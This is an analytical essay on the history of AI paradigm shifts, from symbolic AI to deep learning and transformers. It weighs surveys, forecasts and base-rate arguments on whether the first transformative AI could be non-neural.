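The main ingredients of deep learning were already decades old. Backpropagation, which calculates the slopes for gradient descent layer by layer, dates to 1963 and was reinvented in 1976 and 1988, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). In 1989 researchers used it to train a convolutional network, which checks every part of an image for the same small patterns.

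In 2012 AlexNet, a deep convolutional network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest by more than 10 percentage points. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that in 2011 nobody would have believed the technique would soon be on newspaper front pages.

The transformer followed in 2017 and came out of research on translation. It relied on attention, which other translation researchers had added to neural networks a few years earlier.

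| Method that took over | When | What persuaded researchers | How long it had existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI | Around 1970 | Proofs about simple networks, and the networks' lack of results | About 15 years |
| Statistical learning | 1990s and early 2000s | The cost of writing rules, and better test results | About 20 years in speech recognition |
| Deep learning | From 2012 | A lead of more than 10 points in an image contest | 23 years since the 1989 network |
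| Transformers | From 2017 | Better translations for less training | About 3 years, counting from attention |

### Counting publications

Two studies tried to measure these changes. For *Neurons spike back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières searched Web of Science, an academic database. They found 106,278 publications that used neural terms, such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", and 65,522 that used symbolic ones, such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog". They then tracked the ratio of cited publications between the two groups over time.

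They also mapped the 100 authors most cited in AI papers, linking those who were often cited together. An algorithm divided the map into two tight clusters. This fits their account of the history, in which symbolic researchers had long mocked and excluded people who worked on neural networks.

The search terms limit what the ratio can measure. They leave out Bayesian networks and support vector machines, so the statistical period hardly appears. A paper about AlphaZero might mention both neural networks and tree search, and so count on both sides. If researchers kept using rules but stopped calling the result an expert system, their work could disappear from the symbolic count.

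Hao's study for *MIT Technology Review* counted words in the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the AI section of the preprint server arXiv up to November 2018. It found a move from rules to machine learning by the early 2000s, a rise in neural networks from the early 2010s, and a rise in reinforcement learning in the few years before the study. The words that declined most included "logic", "constraint" and "rule". Hao warns that the section began only in 1993 and contains only a fraction of each year's research.

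The article also names a leading technique for each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Domingos expected the pattern to continue in the 2020s, which would mean the era of deep learning might soon end.

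That hasn't happened. Nearly eight years later, every leading general-purpose AI system is built around a neural network. In April 2026, TechTarget reported that *MIT Technology Review*'s own list of what matters in AI included "LLMs+", the idea that the successor to today's language models might be more language models. Three years of the decade remain, so Domingos could still be right, but the pattern has not held so far in its first real test. Hao's finding about reinforcement learning has held up better, since developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models.

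A count like Hao's would also be harder to interpret today because the field has grown so much. *The Pulse of AI Research*, an anonymous web page, counted about 106,000 papers in 15 months, although it covered four categories and Hao covered only one. In a field of that size, thousands of people could be working on an alternative that accounts for only a tiny percentage of papers.

### Speech and vision

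Paradigm changes are easier to date within a single field, where researchers compare systems on the same test. Speech recognition changed paradigm twice. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a DARPA competition in the 1970s in which statistical systems based on hidden Markov models beat systems that used expert knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each of which produces sounds with certain probabilities.

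Neural networks at first took over only part of speech recognition. In 2011 a team at Microsoft used a deep network to identify the sounds in a recording, but kept a hidden Markov model to arrange them into words. On a standard test of telephone conversations, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Later systems dropped the Markov model.

Computer vision researchers used to design the features a program looked for, such as edges or simple solid shapes. Sutton says they have discarded all these features, and that modern networks keep only convolution and a few assumptions about which changes to an image don't matter.

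### Translation

The method that neural networks replaced in translation was an explicit probability model combined with a search, so it had a lot in common with the alternatives people propose today. In its original form, it translated a French sentence f by looking for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(f | e) × P(e)

P(f | e) came from a table of translated phrases. P(e) came from a language model that counted how often short sequences of words occurred in English. Suppose the table gives "poisson frais" a probability of 0.3 if the English is "fresh fish" and 0.4 if it is "cool fish". If "fresh fish" is 20 times as common in English, the system chooses it, because its combined score is 15 times as high (0.3 × 20 against 0.4 × 1). An engineer could look up every number in this calculation.

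*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) dates the heyday of this method to a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google. Och had trained a system on more than a trillion words, using over a thousand processor cores, and it beat every earlier system. Quality rose by a similar amount each time the training data doubled. If each doubling added half a point to a system's score, a gain of five points would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much text.

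Neural methods were available throughout this period. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model in 2003, and another team used it in a translation system in 2006. The encoder-decoder design, in which one part of a network processes a sentence and another generates the translation, dates from 1997. Researchers revived it in 2013, once GPUs were powerful enough, and within a few years neural systems were winning the field's annual contests.

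*Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) reports that neural systems did significantly better than phrase-based ones in 8 of the 9 language directions they entered in the 2016 machine translation contest. In the paper's own comparison, the neural system made 54% fewer errors than the basic phrase-based one. Google switched to neural translation in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the new system made about 60% fewer errors than the old one on several popular language pairs.

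Neighbouring fields didn't all switch to neural networks at once. In May 2016, *Phrase-based Machine Translation is State-of-the-Art for Automatic Grammatical Error Correction* reported that phrase-based systems were still the best at correcting grammar, though it described a later move to neural models as likely.

Translation has since changed again, but from one kind of neural network to another. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites the contest's annual reports. According to their titles, language models were "here but not quite there yet" in 2023, and their era had begun by 2024.

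### Chess

Chess engines kept using search but eventually changed how they evaluate positions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with massive search, and Sutton recalls that this dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. But Deep Blue still evaluated positions with features that people had designed, and the strongest engines did the same for another two decades.

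*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017) presented DeepMind's AlphaZero. The program needed about 20 million games against itself to become superhuman and about 44 million to beat Stockfish. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), the first took roughly four hours and the second roughly nine, though DeepMind had thousands of specialised chips.

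Stockfish's developers kept alpha-beta search instead of copying this design, and in 2020 they added a small neural network of a kind that programmers had first used for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Because a move changes only a few squares, the engine can update part of the network's calculation instead of repeating all of it, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

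Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points, with a draw worth half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The table applies this formula to figures from Stockfish, Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, and documentation quoted on the chess site Lichess.

| Comparison | Date | Elo difference | Expected share of points |
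|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish with the network against the same engine without it | August 2020 | 93 | 63% |
| Stockfish 12 against Stockfish 11 | September 2020 | About 130 | 68% |
| Network against hand-written evaluation, when developers deleted the latter | August 2023 | About 250 | 81% |
| Stockfish 19 against Stockfish 18, both with networks | September 2026 | Up to 44 | 56% |

The gap between the network and the hand-written evaluation grew from about 90 points to about 250 in three years. The hand-written version had taken many years of expert work and testing.

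A method can be replaced while it is still improving. Stockfish was still getting stronger at chess when it adopted a neural network, and Saphra and colleagues describe neural translation as abruptly ending a decade of growth that had seemed unbeatable. Both cases count against the claim in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that new paradigms have proved useful when scaling up the old one no longer improved results efficiently.

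### Has any field gone back?

Researchers have moved away from neural networks twice, around 1970 and again in the 1990s, after a brief revival in the 1980s. Both times, they had few practical successes to give up. There is no clear case of a field returning to a non-neural method after neural networks became its standard working method.

The closest cases to a shift away from neural networks are small. RHO's robot controller and AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule both use explicit code for work that a network could have done, and DeepMind preferred the scheduling rule to an approach based on deep reinforcement learning. But language models wrote the code in both cases. These examples suggest that code may sometimes replace networks in running a task, but not that people have found a way to learn the task without them.

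### The bitter lesson

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks these changes have a common cause. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress levels off and eventually a more general method overtakes the system by using far more computation. Computing power gets cheaper so quickly that a method able to use more of it has a growing advantage. Sutton calls this lesson bitter because researchers would rather see their own ideas succeed.

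The history of statistical translation supports Sutton. Researchers spent years trying to add grammar and meaning to these systems, but according to Saphra and colleagues, Google's system was still a phrase-based lookup table when the company retired it.

The lesson counts against hand-written systems like Cyc, but not against every non-neural method. Search and learning, the two techniques that Sutton says can use almost unlimited computation, don't require weights. DreamCoder does both and fits Sutton's description quite well.

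A method's gain from extra computation is the key factor. If an unguided program search has 16 options at each step, a thousand times as much computing power lets it reach programs only about 2.5 instructions longer. If a guide narrows the options to two, the gain is about ten instructions. Program synthesis can therefore benefit from scale only with a good guide, and so far the best guides for difficult problems have been neural networks.

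The lesson also suggests that a winning non-neural system might be hard to read. Sutton says that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them. If he is right, a non-neural system could win only by forming most of its own concepts, which would make it more like Byrnes's graph of unlabelled entries than like MYCIN.

Sutton's argument is a short essay about cases chosen in hindsight, and it doesn't show which general method will win. Och's phrase-based translation system succeeded in 2005 through data and computation, but a decade later it lost to another method that could also use both. Human design still plays a part too, since people had to invent convolution and attention.

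### The hardware lottery

Hooker's explanation is more favourable to the ideas that lost. In a "hardware lottery", an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Ordinary processors are good at following complicated instructions but have to move data to and from memory through a narrow channel. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million independent multiplications, and a GPU can do thousands of them at once. Engineers developed GPUs for graphics, and researchers began to use them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

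Symbolic AI had also benefited from the software and hardware of its time. LISP and Prolog, the main AI programming languages until the mid-1990s, suited rules and logic but were awkward for writing neural networks. Most of the special machines built for AI in the 1980s and early 1990s were also better suited to logic programs.

On this view, non-neural methods are weak today partly because of the chips. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. When Hooker wrote, developing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, so manufacturers prefer to design for methods that already have a market. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same pressure could lock the field into transformers at the expense of other neural networks. If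 that pressure can hold back other neural networks, it could do more harm to a method that hardly uses matrix multiplication.

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. There is some evidence that symbolic AI would not have. It had suitable languages, special machines and most of the field's attention for two decades, and the ordinary processors it could also use became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Expert systems still failed, because people couldn't write and maintain enough rules, and faster chips would not have fixed that. Stockfish is further evidence, because it adopted a neural network while running on ordinary processors, which had always suited its hand-written code.

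The hardware lottery better explains the limited success of methods that need a lot of computation but have never had chips designed for them, such as large-scale program search and probabilistic inference. ProbComp, for example, expects large gains from specialized hardware. But GenJAX already runs some probabilistic programs well on GPUs, so the disadvantage varies from method to method.

In both explanations, neural networks needed cheap computation before they could win. The MIT computer scientist Patrick Winston told Discover that the networks produced no impressive results "until computers grew up". Sutton's argument suggests that the rival methods built on human knowledge would have lost on any hardware, while Hooker's suggests that some of the other rivals may never have been tested fairly.

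### How far a few changes can support a base rate

The number of past changes depends on how broadly one groups the approaches. Hao's decade-by-decade list contains five changes. But symbolic approaches and knowledge-based systems belong to one family, and Bayesian networks and support vector machines roughly belong to another. Grouping them this way leaves three changes in about 60 years: from neural networks to symbols, from symbols to statistics, and from statistics back to neural networks. Only the first was a move from networks to explicit rules.

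Three changes of paradigm are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if such changes came at random and at a constant average rate, three in 60 years would be consistent with anything from one every 7 years to one every 97 on average. A constant rate is also doubtful, because the number of researchers, their funding and the power of computers have all grown enormously since the 1950s.

Looking at single fields doesn't solve this problem, because changes in different fields can share a cause. Speech recognition, vision and translation all switched to neural networks within about five years, and cheap GPUs helped in every case. Counting these as three independent changes would make such changes look more common than they are.

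The record is more informative about what happens to the old methods. The parts that people wrote to store knowledge or judgement, such as phrase tables, visual features and Stockfish's chess concepts, have mostly disappeared from the leading systems. Search and checking procedures have lasted much better. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, AlphaZero combined tree search with a network, and Lean checks proofs that language models write. Statistical translation systems' method of predicting text from huge amounts of data also survived, though networks now make the predictions.

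Neural networks replaced some of their rivals and absorbed others. But they absorbed mostly procedures, so this has not preserved the readable knowledge that people hoped to gain from explicit systems.

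## How likely a non-neural route looks in late 2026

Another way to estimate how soon a new paradigm will arrive uses only the age of the current one. Scott Alexander tried this on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, using "Lindy's Law", a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If we know nothing else about a paradigm, we are equally likely to be seeing it at any point in its life. For a paradigm of age a, the chance of replacement within t years is then

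t / (a + t)

which is 50% when t equals a. Transformers date from 2017, so they are nine years old and have a 25% chance of replacement within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance within a little over five years. He concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm have no reason to expect it to be far away.

The answer depends heavily on what might be replaced and when it began.

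| What a successor would replace | Start | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of replacement within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots trained on human ratings | 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 56% |
| Transformers | 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 36% |
| Deep learning, counted from AlexNet | 2012 | 14 | 4.7 years | 26% |
| Deep learning, by Alexander's date | 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 24% |
| Neural networks, counted from the perceptron | 1958 | 68 | 23 years | 7% |

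None of these rows gives the chance of a non-neural successor. The 24% for deep learning includes successors that are also neural networks, and Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks because the human brain is one. The 7% is based on the 68-year age of neural networks, but they were out of favour for much of that time, so their age shows that the idea survives, not that it remains dominant. The same rule would favour symbolic AI slightly more, because it is two years older.

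The estimate also depends on counting in years. Open Philanthropy used a related method to forecast AGI, in which the forecaster has to choose a start date and what counts as one attempt. If each year is an attempt, the result is close to Alexander's. But suppose each unit of research is an attempt, and research has grown by 20% a year since 2010 and continues to. Researchers would then do more work in the next five years than in the previous sixteen, and the chance of a successor to deep learning in those five years would rise from 24% to 61%. That is probably too high, since most of this research is aimed at improving neural networks, not replacing them. Alexander thinks growth in research usually only offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, though he expects AI's contributions to research to make the next paradigm arrive sooner than the rule predicts.

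He also doubts that a new paradigm will be needed while language models keep improving with scale. If they stopped improving, he expects the leading companies to spend a few months testing proposals they already had, then train the best one in their existing data centres. Those centres are full of chips designed for neural networks, so a neural proposal would have an advantage even then.

### Surveys of researchers

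The survey that sceptics cite most often is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which questioned 475 people for a panel on the future of the field. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up existing AI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

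Researchers would answer "unlikely" if they expected a new kind of neural network to succeed, thought that transformers needed a better memory, or thought that AGI was impossible, so this isn't a forecast that AGI will be non-neural. The weaknesses that The Decoder lists from the study include poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning and the lack of a structured memory for events. Researchers are trying to fix all three within neural networks.

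A more relevant question in the survey asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of respondents answered at least half. But only a little over 55% of the sample answered the questions on reasoning, so that figure represents about 160 people, or a third of the sample. Most of them work on topics related to reasoning, which may make them more favourable to symbolic methods. It is also unclear what "half" means, since a system could spend 99% of its computation in a neural network and have 99% of its code outside it. In any case, a system that is half symbolic is still a hybrid. Only 24.8% of respondents put the minimum at 75% or more, so at most a quarter thought the system must be entirely symbolic.

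An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), asked directly which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. It began in November 2012, soon after AlexNet's victory. Invitations went to 549 participants at two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association and 100 of the most cited AI researchers, and 170 responded. Respondents could choose several answers.

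The experts chose cognitive science most often, at 47.9%. Artificial neural networks came fourth, at 39.6%, behind integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience. A still completely unknown method was chosen by 32.5%, logic-based systems by 21.3% and Bayesian networks by 2.6%. About 60% did not choose neural networks, the approach behind every leading system today, though some may have counted them under neuroscience. Experts then had seen far less evidence than experts have now, but their answers are a reason not to treat a present consensus as certain.

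### Forecasts about the paradigm

On the forecasting site Metaculus, Matthew Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* (2020) had a community forecast of a 95% chance of yes in November 2025, from 274 forecasters. On a related question, forecasters gave brain emulation a 1% chance of being the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence.

In an earlier snapshot of Barnett's question, from about October 2024, the median of 267 forecasts was 95%, but the mean was only 84.8%. The mean would be that low if, for example, 88% of the forecasters had answered 95% and the rest 10%. A minority therefore considered a different route quite likely. Forecasters also have little reason to update their answers, because the question stays open until the end of 2099.

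Forecasters are much less sure which kind of neural network will produce AGI. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 51% in February 2026. The question's rules list recurrent, convolutional and state-space networks as alternatives to the transformer, and all of these are neural. If the two sites meant the same thing by AGI, the figures would leave 44% for other kinds of deep learning and 5% for everything else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also seems to expect a move to another kind of neural network. In a remark quoted in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, he bets on a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, an older neural network.

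Small prediction markets should not be read too precisely. Two questions asked, in nearly the same words, whether transformers would still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. In Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), 19 forecasters put the chance at 98% in November 2025. In Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, based on a bet between two researchers, it was 64% the following April. Six traders gave only a 15% chance in Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*

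One Manifold market, *If a huge alignment effort is part of the reason for AI*, does define a new paradigm as anything other than deep learning, and four traders gave one a 58% chance. But that estimate is conditional on superintelligence turning out well partly because people gave up as much as two years of their lead to work on alignment. It suggests what those four traders would expect a very cautious world to build, but is almost no evidence of what will actually be built.

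### The sceptics and the record of 2026

Gary Marcus, François Chollet and Steven Byrnes are often grouped together as critics of language models, but they expect different replacements. Marcus wants hybrids that keep deep learning, and Byrnes's brain-like AGI would probably still be neural. Only Chollet is working on a way to learn without neural networks, through his plan for Symbolic Descent. So if Marcus's or Byrnes's approach succeeded, that would not show that AI had stopped relying on neural networks.

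Neural systems achieved a great deal in 2026, even before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists some of these achievements. AI proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. It also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. It translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted fixes for them.

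These results count against the view that neural networks can only repeat patterns they have seen. They are weaker evidence about work without a clear test of success. A proof checker can confirm a theorem, a test suite can compare a translated program with the original, and an attempted attack can confirm a security flaw. Byrnes's standard in *Foom & Doom 1* is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. None of these results is of that kind. He believes language models will never do it, whatever training or extra software people add, but he gives no argument for this. In 2025 he guessed that AGI was 5 to 25 years away.

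Marcus now argues more from economics. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop, and argues that similar products and falling prices leave little room for profit. He grants that reliability may be improving, but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He could be right about the investments but wrong about the technology, just as railways outlasted many of the companies that built them. A collapse in funding would still help cheaper methods. AlexNot, the symbolic system by Case and Danger, costs far less than a cent per puzzle, but it would need a much wider range of abilities to be a substitute for generative AI.

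Genewein and colleagues partly agree with the sceptics. They report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe, in which developers train a large transformer and then freeze its weights, won't reach human-level AGI. But they describe most of the missing pieces, including much longer memory, learning that continues during use and better decisions in changing environments, as "evolutions" of the paradigm. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training method, and consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict. Their examples include explicit world models and artificial neurons that communicate in spikes. Of these two, only explicit world models might lead away from neural networks.

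### Why Google DeepMind plans for the current paradigm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's reasons for assuming, in its safety planning, that the current paradigm will continue. It describes two ways this assumption could fail. Progress could stop before AI becomes capable of severe harm, or a different paradigm could take over.

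They dispute the first by arguing that more computation, more data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, that all three trends can plausibly continue until about 2030, and that they will keep producing more capable systems. They cite an analysis that found enough power, chips and data for a training run in 2030 about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which would continue growth of about four times a year.

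Against the second, they argue that:

- neural networks have a large head start in money, equipment and trained staff;
- companies have little reason to fund risky alternatives while the present approach works;
- no alternative, mature or new, comes close to matching it.

They raise one objection to the second point themselves, which is that a cheaper method becomes more attractive if each new system costs several times as much as the last. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that neural-network algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, mostly through many small changes. At that rate, a method that matched today's networks at a hundredth of the cost would lose its advantage in a little over four years unless it improved too.

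The assumption covers more than neural networks. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by scale, learning, search and better algorithms, with neural networks as the main example. Their two examples of a departure are uploaded human minds and systems that hardly learn, such as old expert systems. A large program synthesis system that learned from data might therefore count as a continuation of the paradigm, although many of the paper's safety methods wouldn't work on it. The rest of the paper concentrates on models trained by gradient descent.

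Assuming that the current paradigm will continue is also partly a practical choice, because researchers need some idea of what they will be safeguarding before they can design safeguards. Shah and colleagues want methods that developers could apply at short notice if dangerous AI arrived soon, and they can test such methods only on systems from the current paradigm. They acknowledge that if progress stopped, much of their work would be unnecessary, though the danger would also be smaller. If another paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be suitable and they would have to rethink their approach.

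### Paradigms discovered by AI

Human researchers developed all the earlier paradigms, so the historical record may be a poor guide once AI does much of the research. Genewein and colleagues expect AI to help design the architectures, training methods and search algorithms of its successors. They say the automation of AI research has only just begun.

Automating AI research could help neglected ideas in particular. If a company assigns 1% of its research staff to alternatives to neural networks, that is ten people out of 1,000 human researchers, but the equivalent of 1,000 people out of 100,000 automated ones. The company would not have 100 times as many chips for their experiments, though, and the value of some ideas becomes clear only in large training runs.

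*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the opposite possibility, in which today's architectures can't reach AGI and can't invent the ones that would. The second part became less plausible when an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But a computer could check that algorithm's proof, whereas researchers would have to judge a new way of learning from experiments that might look unimpressive at first.

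Byrnes expects language models to help find the next paradigm only in the way programming tools and online paper archives already do. He is not sure it matters if he is wrong, because his concern is what happens after the change. But it does affect which kind of transformative AI comes first. An AI that could invent and develop a new paradigm mostly by itself would probably speed up science enough to count as transformative already. In that case, the first transformative AI would be a neural network.

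AI researchers might also decide that they don't need an alternative to neural networks. A trader in Manifold's market on attention stopped betting against transformers because they expected the field to largely abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If AI systems doing research make faster progress by improving their own training than by starting again, they could entrench neural networks. A non-neural system is therefore less likely to arrive first than to eventually become the most capable, and nobody has good evidence about how likely the latter is.

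### An illustrative calculation

The chance that the first transformative AI is non-neural is the chance that deep learning doesn't produce it, multiplied by the chance that, in that case, the system that gets there first has a non-neural core. The core is the part that holds most of the system's knowledge and does most of its thinking. The figures below are only illustrative.

| View | Deep learning doesn't get there first | Its successor has a non-neural core | Chance of a non-neural route |
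|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in neural networks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Moderately doubtful | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Close to the sceptics | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |

Barnett's question can be used as a rough check on the first number. Its median implies a 5% chance that deep learning doesn't produce transformative AI first, and its mean implies about 15%. Multiplying these by 0.3 gives 1.5% and 4.6%. Given neural systems' results in 2026, 0.4 looks hard to defend, unless transformative AI requires something those results don't cover, such as running a business for years.

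There is almost no evidence for the second number. The human brain and the world's stock of chips both favour another neural design. But if deep learning failed despite enormous investment, the reason might also apply to anything that stores its knowledge in learned weights, which would make an explicit alternative more likely than it seems now. The two numbers therefore can't be chosen separately, and someone who expects deep learning to fail should have a particular reason in mind.

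A probability between 1% and 6% seems reasonable on this evidence. A much lower one would require more confidence than the record of experts in 2012 justifies.

Hybrids need a separate estimate because they are far more likely than purely non-neural systems. Most AI agents are already hybrids in a weak sense. In a strong hybrid, explicit code would make the final decisions or store much of the knowledge, as in proof search with a checker or the design that Metis Reasoning has proposed. If there is an 80% chance that deep learning produces transformative AI first, and half of those cases involve a strong hybrid, then the chance of a strong hybrid is 40%, nearly seven times the 6% for a non-neural core. These numbers are invented too, but the assumption of one half is easier to defend than any of the figures for a purely non-neural system, because proof checkers and program search already work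 well alongside neural networks.
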